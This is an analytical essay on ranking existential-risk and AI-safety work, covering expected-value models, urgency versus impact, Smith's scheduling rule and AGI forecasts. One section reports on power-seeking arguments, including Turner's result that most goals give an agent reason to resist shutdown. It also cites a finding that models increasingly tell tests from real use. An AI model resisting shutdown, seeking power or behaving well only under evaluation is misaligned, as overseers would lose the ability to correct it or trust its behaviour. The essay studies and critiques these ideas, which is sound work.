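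Suppose that every century of human existence is worth v, and that in every century humanity has the same chance r of going extinct. If humanity survives this century, it gains v. It has a 1 − r chance of surviving the next century and gaining v again, and so on. The expected value of surviving this century is therefore:

v + v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + … = v/r

Now suppose a project removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later risk unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Multiplying this by the value of survival gives the value of the project:

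fr × v/r = fv

The table shows a project that removes a tenth of this century's risk. The level of risk, r, cancels out of the project's value because a higher r gives the project more risk to remove but also means that humanity will probably not last long afterward.

| Risk in every century | Increase in the chance of survival | Expected centuries if humanity survives this one | Value of the project |
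|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 points | 5 | 0.1 century |
| 2% | 0.2 points | 50 | 0.1 century |
| 0.2% | 0.02 points | 500 | 0.1 century |

Even a project that removed all of this century's risk would be worth only as much as one century, which is a lot but far less than the value of a billion years.

A fixed reduction in extinction risk is worth less when the risk in each century is higher. If each century has 10 billion lives and a 20 percent risk of extinction, surviving this one is worth 50 billion lives, so the project that lowers the chance of extinction by one in 100,000 is worth 500,000 lives. With Bostrom's figure of 10^16 lives, the same project would be worth 100 billion. At 10 billion lives a century, that figure would require humanity to last an average of a million centuries, with a risk of only about one in a million in each.

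Thorstad tests whether more generous assumptions support the larger figure. If value grows linearly, so that the tenth century is ten times as valuable as the first, removing a tenth of this century's 20 percent risk is worth half as much as the present century. If value grows with the square of time, so that the tenth century is a hundred times as valuable, it is worth 4.5 times as much as the present century. If value stays constant, removing a tenth of the risk in every future century is worth only five-ninths of a century. These values are small because the risk is high. With a risk of 0.02 percent, reducing only this century's risk by a tenth would be worth 500 centuries under linear growth and 5 million under quadratic growth.

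None of this affects the argument about people alive now. If the chance of extinction in their lifetimes is 20 percent, cutting it by a tenth saves 160 million of 8 billion lives in expectation. If the chance is 0.2 percent, the same proportional cut saves 1.6 million. Higher risk makes prevention more valuable here because the number of lives at stake doesn't shrink as the risk rises. Thorstad himself accepts that some work on existential risk may be cheap enough that its benefits to living people alone justify it.

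### Whether the danger will pass

A high present risk and an enormous future can both exist if the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilizations pass through a "time of perils", when they have the technology to destroy themselves but have not yet learned to control it. Suppose the dangerous period lasts N centuries, including this one, after which the risk drops to a lower level s. A safe future is then worth v(1 − s)/s, and Thorstad shows that the project is worth:

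fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N − 1) × v(1 − s)/s

The value of reducing risk this century has two parts. The first is the benefit during the dangerous period, which is always worth less than one century. The second is the value of a better chance of reaching safety, which can be very large. The table gives the value, in centuries, of removing a tenth of a 20 percent risk this century.

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
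|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The danger has to be short as well as temporary. *High risk, low reward* compares someone who has a 20 percent chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who has the same chance every day for a year. The first person should try very hard to get through Saturday. The second will almost certainly die within the year even if they survive the first day, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

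Thorstad examines three reasons to expect a sharp fall in risk. One is Sagan and Ord's hope that humanity will grow wiser, for instance by becoming more united. But if a country with 5 percent of the world's people united with everyone else, its government would have only 20 times as many lives to consider. For China and India, which each have more than 15 percent, it would be less than seven times as many. Even a 20-fold fall would reduce risk from 20 percent to 1 percent, not to 0.01 percent.

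The second reason is economic. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's growth model, as people become richer, they value extra consumption less and survival more, so they spend more on safety until the risk falls toward zero. *High risk, low reward* calls this one of the best arguments available but finds two problems. Aschenbrenner treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas the risks from AI and engineered diseases come from new technology. He also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, although each country would prefer that others pay.

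The third reason is that settling space would probably not protect humanity from AI. A colony on Mars would guard against an asteroid, but Ord estimates the total existential risk from natural causes at only one in 10,000 per century. An AI able to defeat everyone on Earth could very likely reach Mars too.

These are good objections, but they leave out the possibility that matters most here. Some futurists expect that advanced AI would itself end the dangerous period, perhaps by putting civilization under the control of a single entity able to manage every other risk. Thorstad mentions this in a footnote and sets it aside because it raises too many questions for one paper. If these futurists are right, safely building such a machine could have the value shown in the bottom row of the table. People would also have to trust that entity to remain competent and benevolent for thousands of centuries.

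Longtermists don't need to be sure that the danger will pass. If there is a 1 percent chance that it will last two centuries and then fall to 0.01 percent, that possibility alone adds 1.6 centuries to the project's expected value, 16 times what the project is worth if the risk never changes. Most of the expected value then comes from an outcome that the longtermist thinks is only 1 percent likely.

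### Tiny chances of enormous value

Relying on unlikely outcomes can lead to strange choices. If a stranger promises to save 10^30 lives in return for your savings, and you think there is one chance in 10^20 that he can, the expected value is 10 billion lives. Philosophers call it fanaticism when very small chances of vast value outweigh any certain benefit. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Greaves and MacAskill's paper gives a more realistic case, in which someone spends $1 billion on controlling superintelligence for a one in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, when the money could help many people now with near certainty.

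Greaves and MacAskill regard this as one of the most serious objections to their view, but they reply, among other things, that rejecting fanaticism also has implausible consequences. A 99 percent chance of saving 100,000 people seems better than saving 1,000 for certain, and a 98 percent chance of saving 10 million seems better still. If each step multiplies the number of lives by 100 and the chance by 0.99, the chance of saving anyone falls below one in 100,000 after about 1,150 steps. Anyone who would still rather save the original 1,000 has to say which step was a mistake, or accept that a series of improvements can make things worse.

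One way to avoid the problem is to ignore any chance below some threshold. This works badly when many people contribute to the same result. Suppose a million people could each lower the chance of extinction by one in 100 million. Together they would lower it by 1 percentage point, but each might decide that such a small contribution isn't worth making.

The version limited to living people mostly avoids this objection, because at most about 8 billion lives are at stake. A chance smaller than one in 8 billion is worth less than one life, so absurdly small chances cannot dominate every choice. If the catastrophe in the $1 billion example would kill everyone, the money saves 80,000 living people in expectation, at $12,500 each, far below the $7 million that American regulators will pay. A practical doubt remains about whether anyone can tell a project with one chance in 100,000 of success from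 one with a chance of one in 100 million.

### Ignorance of the far future

Another objection is that nobody knows how present actions will affect the distant future. According to the Global Priorities Institute, Greaves and MacAskill consider five forms of this worry. An action may have countless accidental effects, such as changing which people meet and have children. There may be important possibilities that nobody has thought of. Any exact probability may be arbitrary, or the evidence may support only a wide range of probabilities. Some people prefer to avoid gambles whose odds they don't know. Greaves and MacAskill conclude that none of these defeats their argument.

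The accidental effects are the easiest to deal with, since they are as likely to be good as bad and there is no reason to expect them to favor either choice. A wide range of probabilities is harder, especially when it includes harm. Ord opposes research on deflecting asteroids, even though it seems purely protective, because the same technology could direct an asteroid toward Earth. Research on controlling AI might similarly make powerful systems easier to sell, so that they come into use sooner.

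Suppose the evidence suggests that the research could do anything from raising the risk by one in 100,000 to lowering it by three in 100,000. Someone who takes the midpoint gets a reduction of one in 100,000 and should support the research. But someone who thinks the evidence doesn't favor any point in the range cannot say whether the research does more good than harm. Multiplying by 10^16 lives widens the range without answering that question.

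Longtermists can reply that preventing extinction has at least one lasting effect that people can predict. Most actions have effects that fade or change direction over centuries, but humanity cannot recover from extinction. Longtermists still need some reason to think that the centuries made possible by preventing it will be good.

People who count only present lives don't need to know anything about distant centuries, so that part of the objection doesn't affect them. But they face the same doubt about whether safety research raises or lowers the risk. That doubt gives the team of five a reason to prefer work that would be useful under several assumptions and to avoid projects that mainly make AI systems more powerful.

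### Doubt that AI would seize power

All these calculations assume that AI could cause extinction in the first place. A common argument for thinking so is that power is useful for almost any goal, so a capable machine will try to gain it. Philosophers call this idea instrumental convergence. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together:

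- Power would help agents with many different goals.
- Many intelligent agents would pursue power.
- Many would pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control.

Only the third claim leads to catastrophe, and it does not follow from the first two. Thorstad points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law.

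Thorstad then considers the argument that people will build machines with the wrong goals. Some of these errors are harmless, as when a system gives slightly too much weight to people drinking green tea. The documented errors also come mainly from simple systems. One program learned to collect keys when its designers wanted it to open chests. Thorstad thinks modern language models are much less likely to misunderstand people this badly. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up its research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

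The conversation is weak evidence about how a more capable system would behave. It shows that the model could recognize the acceptable answer, but a system can know what people want without being motivated to do it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes good behavior under questioning less reassuring.

Other researchers have tried to prove mathematically that machines will seek power. In a model that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021, an agent can shut itself down or enter one of two rooms, one of which offers more choices. Each situation has a reward, and the researchers consider every way of swapping these rewards among the situations. They show that at least as many arrangements favor the room with more choices as favor shutting down. They conclude that most goals give an agent a reason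 to avoid being switched off, and conjecture that agents will also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

Thorstad makes three criticisms. First, the theorem shows only that agents would resist shutdown, which is not the same as trying to disempower humanity. Second, the problem might be easy to fix. Designers could replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland, where the agent only counts sheep. By Turner's method of counting, most goals would then favor entering Dreamland. Third, if a clever agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, the number of states was never a good guide to its behavior.

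The last criticism is that exchanging rewards reveals little about a trained agent. Thorstad would rather help an old woman across the street than rob her. Reversing those two values would make him a robber, but this does not mean he narrowly avoided becoming one. Training similarly makes some goals much more likely than others.

These criticisms show that two leading arguments fall short of proof. They don't show that the danger is negligible, and Thorstad doesn't claim they do. They also concern machines that seek power for themselves, but Jones describes a second route to disaster, in which people use AI to design a virus far deadlier than smallpox. That could happen whether or not the AI seeks power.

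Doubts about the probability of extinction can weaken the argument about living people more than they weaken the longtermist one. Even a hundredfold cut in the estimated risk leaves an enormous expected loss when 10^16 lives are at stake, but a much smaller cut can change the decision when the number is 8 billion. Someone who lowers their estimate of the chance of extinction from 1 percent to 0.1 percent after reading Thorstad, but keeps Jones's other baseline values, would recommend spending nothing on AI safety instead of 15.8 percent of GDP.

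Most of Shulman and Thornley's program would still be justified without the risk from AI, because AI is only one of the dangers they consider. Excluding it lowers their estimate of the risk over the next century from 17 percent to about 8 percent. They calculate that their proposed spending on pandemics would be worthwhile even if it prevented only outbreaks about as bad as COVID-19. The $10 billion for AI and a year of the team's work on control would need a separate justification.

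## How to combine urgency and impact in one ranking

The team of five could conclude that research on control is worth more than an audit of the court program and still do the audit first. The team judges which problem matters more by comparing what the two projects would achieve in total, but it chooses which to work on first by comparing what it would lose by postponing each one. It may lose very little by postponing the more valuable project for a year.

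Charlie Guthmann's two buttons, from the jackchang110 discussion, show the difference between urgency and impact. The 2-unit button is more valuable, but the 1-unit button should come first because it works only this year. Guthmann also imagines a student with a quiz on Monday worth 10 percent of the grade and a test on Friday worth 20 percent. If the student will have plenty of time to study for the test after Monday, they should study for the quiz first. If the teacher moved the quiz to Wednesday, it would be less urgent but still worth 10 percent.

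### When the larger option may close early

The 2-unit button is certain to work next year, but a real opportunity may not last that long. A sympathetic official could leave office, or a company could release the system that researchers hoped to change. Suppose the smaller option is worth a and is open only this year. The larger option is worth b, and there is a probability p that it will close before next year. The expected totals are:

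- Smaller option first: a + (1 − p)b
- Larger option first: b

The smaller option should come first only when p is below a/b. If the options are worth 1 and 2, that threshold is 50 percent. If they are worth 1 and 1,000, it is 0.1 percent, so a one in 500 chance that the larger option closes early is enough to put it first.

This compares the losses from delaying each option. Postponing the smaller one loses a, and postponing the larger one loses pb on average. The same comparison works when delay destroys only part of a project's value. For example, delaying the court audit by a year would lose 12 of its 60 years of benefit.

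The rough estimates for the research on control ranged from 160,000 years of life (4,000 lives) down to 16 years. The table treats a year in prison as equal to a year of life lost. The research should come first if the chance that a year's delay would make it worthless is higher than the figure in the table.

| Value of the research, in years | Research comes first if the chance is above |
|---|---|
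| 160,000 | 0.0075% |
| 1,600 | 0.75% |
| 16 | 75% |

Someone who accepts the estimate in the top row will do the research first if there is almost any doubt that it will still be useful next year. In the bottom row, the research is worth much less than the audit, but it should still come first if it is very likely to be useless later. The thresholds differ by a factor of 10,000 because the estimates of value differ by that much. Two people could therefore agree exactly on how likely the research is to become useless and still choose opposite orders.

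The right value for b is what the team's own work would add, which is far smaller than the value of preventing extinction altogether. Setting b to 8 billion lives, an easy mistake, would make the threshold so low that no present harm could come first.

In the forum post *How to factor urgency when comparing problems?*, lamparita (2025) asks how to compare risks of enormous suffering that people must prevent this century with problems that might be infinitely important but can wait. If waiting loses nothing, the risks with a deadline come first, however important the other problems are. But if a problem is infinitely important, any chance at all that waiting will make it harder to solve puts it first. Ranking problems by expected loss therefore still lets tiny chances of enormous value decide the order.

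### What the two-option example leaves out

The example assumes that each option takes a full year, that the team can do only one at a time, and that doing one doesn't change the value of the other. It also assumes that the team has nothing useful to do in the second year if it does the larger option first.

That last assumption is rarely true. Suppose other work worth c will be available next year. Doing the larger option first yields b + c, while doing the smaller one first yields a + (1 − p)b + pc, so the threshold becomes (a − c)/(b − c). With options worth 1 and 2 and other work worth 0.5, it drops from 50 percent to about 33 percent. If the other work is worth 1, the threshold is zero, because the team can do the larger option now and something just as good as the smaller one next year. A foundation that receives similar proposals every month should therefore give little weight to the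 deadline on any one of them.

If the team has enough people to finish both options this year, it doesn't have to choose which to do first. If it doesn't, it may still be able to work on both at once. Suppose one of the five people could finish the smaller option alone while the other four completed four-fifths of the larger one. With options worth 1 and 2, the team would have 2.6 units by the end of the year even if the larger option then closed, compared with 2 from doing only the larger option or 1 from doing only the smaller. This assumes that unfinished work keeps its value, which is reasonable for a set of separate audits but not for a partly developed vaccine.

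### The ITN framework

Foundations and career advisers often compare problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness, a method known as the ITN framework. The version in *How to make a difference*, a career guide from the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, covers how large a problem is, how many people and resources already go into it, and how easy progress would be. It has no separate criterion for urgency.

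A more precise version, 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, defines the three factors as ratios:

- Importance: good done / percentage of the problem solved
- Tractability: percentage of the problem solved / percentage increase in resources
- Neglectedness: percentage increase in resources / extra person or dollar

When you multiply the three together, the percentages cancel and leave the good done by each extra person or dollar.

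Suppose that current spending on a problem is $10 million, that doubling it would solve a tenth of the problem, and that solving the problem completely would save 100,000 years of healthy life each year. Hiring one more person for $100,000 raises spending by 1 percent, which solves about 0.1 percent of the problem and saves 100 years of healthy life each year.

80,000 Hours scores each factor on a scale where two extra points mean ten times as much, so people can add scores instead of multiplying ratios. A problem that scores 6 for importance, 6 for tractability and 8 for neglectedness has a total of 20. The organization is reasonably confident in a ranking when two totals differ by at least 4 points, which is a hundredfold difference. It considers a gap of 3 points or less a close call, even though 3 points is about a thirtyfold difference.

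### Where to put urgency

Participants in the jackchang110 discussion disagreed about whether the framework should include urgency. One of them, Pablo, thinks urgency can help people find promising problems but should stay out of the formula. He argues that the product must be in units of good done per person or dollar, and he sees no natural way to multiply by a fourth factor without changing those units. A researcher following his advice might notice that a law is about to pass, look into it, and then estimate the usual three factors.

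This keeps the arithmetic simple, but it gives the researcher no way to decide which problem to work on first. The three factors describe what an extra person would achieve now, not how much would be lost if everyone waited, and that loss can be very different for two problems with the same product.

Another proposal, which MichaelStJules favors in a reply to lamparita, is to include urgency in neglectedness by counting the resources a problem will receive in the future as well as those it gets today. If a problem can wait, other people will probably work on it eventually, so it is less neglected than it looks, whereas few people will get to an urgent problem in time.

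The period over which to measure a problem's neglectedness depends on the problem. A footnote in 80,000 Hours' career guide compares malaria nets with a malaria vaccine. Nets last about two years, so the value of another net depends on how many people receive nets in the same two years. A vaccine needs to be invented only once, so the value of more research depends on all the research ever done. Research on controlling advanced AI resembles the vaccine, so an estimate of its neglectedness should include the work that people will do before such AI arrives. The amount of future work is difficult to forecast, and 80,000 Hours acknowledges that it has no general way to allow for it.

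Urgency also depends on more than future resources. Even if a hundred lawyers were certain to start work on the court program next January, the defendants it harms this year would still lose months of their lives.

Some people would put urgency under tractability instead, because a problem can be much easier to solve early. Campaigners against octopus farming, for example, have a better chance now, while the industry is small, than in five or ten years, when it may have investors and employees to defend it. The same reasoning applies to a draft law or an unreleased AI model. This approach works well for opportunities to act that are shrinking, but it doesn't easily account for the urgency of a continuing harm that will be just as easy to stop next year.

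ElliotJDavies suggested in the jackchang110 discussion that urgency could also be part of importance, because missing some chances would affect everyone who lives later. Guthmann objects that a deadline doesn't make a problem larger, just as the quiz in his example is worth 10 percent of the grade whichever day the student takes it.

Guthmann's own proposal is to let the terms of the formula vary with time, so that it gives the good done per dollar at a particular date. The units still cancel. For instance, knocking on doors the day before an election is worth more than knocking on them three years earlier. This is the most complete of the proposals because a closing window, a continuing harm and the arrival of other workers all change the result for a later date. It also requires the most guesswork, and Guthmann wasn't sure it would be useful in practice.

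Suppose one problem scores 20 and another 22, so that a year of work now does 100 units of good on the first and 1,000 on the second. Next year, a year of work will do only 10 units of good on the first problem but still 1,000 on the second. Starting with the first problem does 1,100 units of good over the two years, compared with 1,010 for the reverse order, so the lower-scoring problem should come first.

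Suppose instead that the 22-point problem will fall to 900 units by next year. Starting with the 20-point problem then yields only 1,000 units, so the order reverses. But a fall from 1,000 to 900 lowers a score by less than a tenth of a point. ITN scores are too coarse to settle the order in cases like this, since the method treats even a 3-point gap as a close call.

A problem's growth rate is useful for long-term planning but is an unreliable guide to urgency. BrownHairedEevee, another participant in the jackchang110 discussion, calls this rate "stickiness" and gives farm animal suffering as an example of a problem that is growing and global poverty as one that has been shrinking. For plans of 50 years or more, it makes sense to avoid problems that will disappear without help. But poverty does irreversible harm every year even while it shrinks, whereas a backlog of misfiled records could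 double every year and nothing would be lost by waiting, if a clerk could sort it all at any time.

One user's post on the forum page *Cause prioritization* also makes a case for using the framework less. It argues that neglectedness is only a clue to tractability, since heavy spending suggests that other people have already taken the best opportunities. But much of that spending may be wasteful, and the post cites valuable projects that funders found in the crowded fields of scientific research and American politics. It recommends estimating directly what extra work would achieve. That is good advice for the team of five, which is choosing between two particular projects. The team can estimate what the audit would achieve this year and next without first deciding how neglected biased software is as a whole. The three factors are more useful to a foundation that has to screen hundreds of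 problems it knows little about.

### Counting urgency twice

Someone dissatisfied with all these proposals might simply add a fourth score for urgency. This usually counts the same thing twice.

Suppose a legislature will vote this summer on the problem with a total score of 20, where one extra person saves 100 years of healthy life a year. Doubling the resources would solve 10 percent of the problem before the vote, but only 1 percent afterward. The tractability score of 6 already reflects the open window, because it describes what people can achieve before the vote. If an analyst adds 2 points for urgency, the total of 22 wrongly implies that the approaching vote has made an extra person ten times more effective, saving 1,000 years of healthy life a year instead of 100.

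Counting future resources creates the same danger. Suppose two problems each receive $10 million this year. The first can receive no more before its window closes, while the second will stay open for years and receive $100 million in total. On the 80,000 Hours scale, their neglectedness scores are 8 and 6, which gives the urgent problem a tenfold advantage. Adding 2 more points for urgency would count the closing window twice and turn the tenfold advantage into a hundredfold one.

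Estimating each project's value at two starting dates avoids the problem, because the two estimates already include every effect of the deadline.

### Cost of delay divided by duration

The two-option example gave both projects the same duration. W. E. Smith published an exact rule for projects of different lengths in the 1950s. *Elements of Scheduling* (Lawler, Queyranne, Schulz and colleagues, 2020) explains it for a machine that can do one job at a time.

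Each job has a duration p and a weight w, the harm done per unit of time until the job is finished. A schedule's total harm is the sum, over all jobs, of weight times completion time. Doing the jobs in descending order of w/p minimizes this total, a result known as Smith's rule.

Suppose a team has a short repair that takes one month and a long one that takes five. The short repair would stop 3 units of harm a month, and the long one would stop 10.

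| Order | Cost of the short repair's delay | Cost of the long repair's delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short repair first | 3 × 1 = 3 | 10 × 6 = 60 | 63 |
| Long repair first | 3 × 6 = 18 | 10 × 5 = 50 | 68 |
| Equal time on both at first | 3 × 2 = 6 | 10 × 6 = 60 | 66 |

The short repair has a ratio of 3 and the long one a ratio of 2, so the short repair comes first, even though the long one would stop a harm more than three times as large. Doing the short repair first delays the long one by a month, which adds 10 units of harm, while doing the long repair first delays the short one by five months, which adds 15.

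The proof for any number of jobs uses the same comparison. If a schedule isn't in order of w/p, some job comes immediately before one with a higher ratio. Swapping the two lowers the total weighted completion time and doesn't affect any other job. Repeating such swaps eventually puts all the jobs in order, so no other order can be better.

The last row of the table shows the drawback of dividing time equally between two problems, which can seem like a fair compromise. The short repair finishes a month later than it could have, and the long repair finishes no sooner. Lawler and colleagues state that interrupting jobs never lowers the total cost in this kind of problem. A team might have other reasons to split its time, such as keeping two groups of supporters happy, but it should know that some work will finish later as a result.

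### When the rule needs adjusting

Smith's rule assumes that a delayed repair loses the same amount every month. Suppose instead that the long repair would achieve nothing unless finished within five months, and that missing this deadline would lose 50 units. Doing the short repair first would then lose all 50, while doing the long repair first would delay the short one by five months and lose only 15. When a repair has a deadline, the team has to compare the total loss under each complete schedule.

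Lawler and colleagues give a version of the rule for projects that pay off only once, when they are complete. If w is the value on completion, p is the time the project takes, and future value shrinks at a continuous rate r, the best order is by w/(e^(rp) − 1), highest first. At a rate of 3 percent a year, a five-year project worth 20 should come before a one-year project worth 3. At 20 percent, the one-year project should come first. A constant risk that both projects will become useless has the same effect as a discount rate, so a high risk of this kind is a reason to start with work the team can finish quickly.

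The ranking also depends on how people divide the work into jobs. If the first month of the long repair would stop half of its harm, that month has a ratio of 5 and should come before the short repair. That order lowers the total harm from 43 to 41. 80,000 Hours similarly warns that fighting malaria will look more pressing than improving global health, because it is an especially promising part of global health. An advocate could move a project up the list by describing its best part separately, so the team should break every project into parts before ranking any of them.

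If a new short repair arrives every month, Smith's rule will postpone the long repair forever. With these numbers that is correct, because stopping for five months to do the long repair would save 10 a month but leave five short repairs permanently waiting, with a combined cost of delay of 15 a month. To do both kinds of repair, the team needs more people. If the long repair's cost of delay later rises above 15 a month, its ratio will exceed 3 and it should go first. A team that calculated the ranking only once would miss this change.

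With two or more teams, it is still best for each team to do its own jobs in order of w/p, as *Faster Minimization of Total Weighted Completion Time on Parallel Machines* (2025) explains, but dividing the jobs between teams is harder. Suppose two one-month jobs each cause a loss of 1 for every month until they are finished, and a two-month job causes a loss of 2. All three have a ratio of 1. If each team starts with a short job and one then does the long job, the total loss is 8. If one team does the long job while the other does both short ones, it is 7. *The Exact Robustness of Smith's Rule with Predicted Processing Times* (Ayalon and Cohen, 2026) cites a proof that taking the next job from a single list leads to a total loss at most about 21 percent higher than under the best plan.

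### How much bad estimates matter

Nobody knows exactly how long research will take. Ayalon and Cohen calculate how much this uncertainty can worsen the order that Smith's rule produces. They suppose that each job's true duration lies between its estimate and α times its estimate. With one team, the sum of the jobs' completion times, weighted by importance, is then at most √α times what the best order would give. No fixed method of choosing an order from the same estimates can guarantee a better result.

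If a team might overestimate some jobs and underestimate others, each by a factor of two, α is 4 and the total cost is at most twice the minimum. The worst case requires many jobs to be in exactly the wrong order, so the loss is usually smaller.

For AI, the cost of delay is much harder to estimate than the duration, and the same limit applies to errors in it. Lawler and colleagues note that if you exchange every job's duration with its weight and reverse the order, the total cost stays the same. An error in the weights therefore does as much damage as an equal error in the durations. If a team might overstate the cost of delay tenfold for some projects and understate it tenfold for others, α is 100, and the order it chooses could be up to ten times as costly as the best one. Errors of that size are plausible for research on extreme risks, so a ranking that includes such research is much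 less trustworthy than a ranking of software repairs.

The team can resolve some doubts quickly before it ranks anything. Suppose the research on control is worth doing only if nobody else has already done it and its method works on current models. Searching the literature takes one week and has a 30 percent chance of ruling the project out. Testing the method takes ten weeks and has a 50 percent chance of ruling it out. Starting with the search takes 8 weeks on average, because the team can skip the test if the search rules the project out, while starting with the test takes 10.5. The general rule from Lawler and colleagues, which engineers use to look for faults in machines, is to start with the check that takes the least time relative to its chance of failure.

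### The urgent-important grid

Many people rank their work with a simpler tool, a grid that sorts tasks by whether they are urgent and whether they are important. Managers often name it after President Dwight Eisenhower, who quoted a remark about urgent and important problems in a 1954 speech. The usual advice is to do urgent and important tasks immediately, schedule important tasks that aren't urgent, delegate urgent tasks that aren't important, and drop the rest.

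The grid helps identify tasks that deserve no time, but it is a poor way to choose between near-term and long-term AI. If Baum's claim is right, near-term AI is more urgent and long-term AI has more impact. These comparisons don't justify classifying near-term AI as urgent but not important and delegating the court audit. Near-term impacts could be milder than those of the other two periods and still ruin many people's lives, and there may be nobody to delegate the audit to.

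A more serious problem is that the grid doesn't show how to weigh urgency against importance. Suppose an option worth 1 closes this year, and an option worth 2 has a 1 percent chance of closing early. The smaller option should come first, because 1 percent is well below the threshold of 50 percent. If the larger option is worth 1,000 instead, it should come first, because 1 percent is above the threshold of 0.1 percent. In both cases, the smaller option is in the grid's box for urgent but less important options, and the larger one is in the box for important but less urgent options.

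### A short procedure

A team with a few possible projects can rank them as follows:

1. Describe each project specifically enough to estimate how long it would take. State which people and periods count, and measure every project in the same unit.
2. Estimate what each project would achieve if it started now, and what it would achieve if it started at the next realistic date. Allow for continuing harm, closing windows, and work that other people will do in the meantime. Don't add a separate score for urgency.
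3. Drop any project that is worth less than the other work the team could do with the same time, even if it has a deadline.
4. If waiting costs about the same each month, divide that cost by the project's duration and begin with the highest result.
5. If a window might close, write out the possible orders and compare their expected totals, including whatever the team would do with any time left over.
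6. Multiply and divide the least certain estimate by ten. If the order doesn't change, begin. If it does, look for a quick way to improve that estimate, and set a date to stop looking.
7. Repeat the calculation when a project ends, a deadline moves or a new project appears.

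## How to divide effort when the date of advanced AI is unknown

Research on controlling a very capable machine is useful only if people finish it before the machine exists. To judge how likely that research is to lose its value next year, the team of five has to estimate when advanced AI will arrive. Forecasts range from 2027 to the next century, and some of the best-known ones moved by years during 2026.

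### How the calendar has moved since 2020

A forecast of human-level AI within 25 years was early when Baum was writing, but is late now. Toby Ord's essay *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought in March 2026, discusses how to plan when the date is so uncertain. Ord points out that the average forecast on Metaculus, a website where people predict future events, fell from about 50 years away to about 5 over a five-year period. He also cites Helen Toner's observation that people with "long" timelines used to say there was no sign of human-level AI arriving in the next 30 years, and that many of them now expect it in 10 or 20.

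Company leaders have changed their forecasts too. In December 2025, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly what Baum calls long-term AI, could be five to ten years away. By October 2026, his estimate was 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. Hassabis has acknowledged that he chose some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take the technology more seriously, so his dates deserve a little less weight.

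The AI Futures Project, the group behind the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, revises its forecasts every few months. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all six of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

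The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, reports a much later date. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?"), compares the institute's survey with the AI Futures Project's forecasts and shows that the two groups are predicting different things.

| Forecaster | What the forecast is about | Date |
|---|---|---|
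| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI researchers that a company would choose over the best human researchers working without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35 to 65 percent chance before 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI that passes a set of written tests and plays a video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | General AI that passes harder tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 |
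| Ord, March 2026 | AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals, and that doubles the rate of scientific progress | Median of 2038 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April and May 2026 | AI that outperforms top professionals at 90 percent of non-physical work, for at most five times the cost | Median of 2050 |

The forecasts from Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. The 2050 date instead assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. The institute's panel gave that an 80 percent chance, which implies roughly a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050.

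The first and last rows could both be right. AI might take over most AI research in 2027 and still be unable to do many other professional jobs for years. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), an interview recorded in July, Ord compares a newly built superintelligence to an exceptionally bright graduate who has never had a job. He thinks the system could take anywhere from six months to 20 years to become competent in senior roles, depending on the job, because some of the necessary experience takes calendar time to acquire.

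A forecast is much less useful if it doesn't define what it predicts. Lee's example is the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, which predicts "AGI 2027" without saying what would count as AGI. The report grades its own predictions each year. It scored last year's ten as two right, five partly right and three wrong, but this one will be hard to grade without a definition.

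### The evidence behind the November forecasts

The largest reason for the change in November was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at the AI company Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that they found the test scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

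METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. The extra speed is 0.9 times the old rate, so AI's share is about 0.7. Adding that to the old rate gives 1.7, the figure Lifland and colleagues use for the speedup due to AI. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model implied less than a 4 percent chance of a speedup that large by November.

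The estimate of 1.9 is much less certain than its confidence interval suggests. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzed the tests, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies. At 1.4, the same arithmetic gives a speedup from AI of about 1.3. Outsiders can't check which figure is best, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

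OpenAI published richer data on its own research the same month. The data showed only a small increase in the rate of progress on a similar measure, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The article adds that even among people who fear an AI takeover, most expect the extreme risks in a few years, not a few months.

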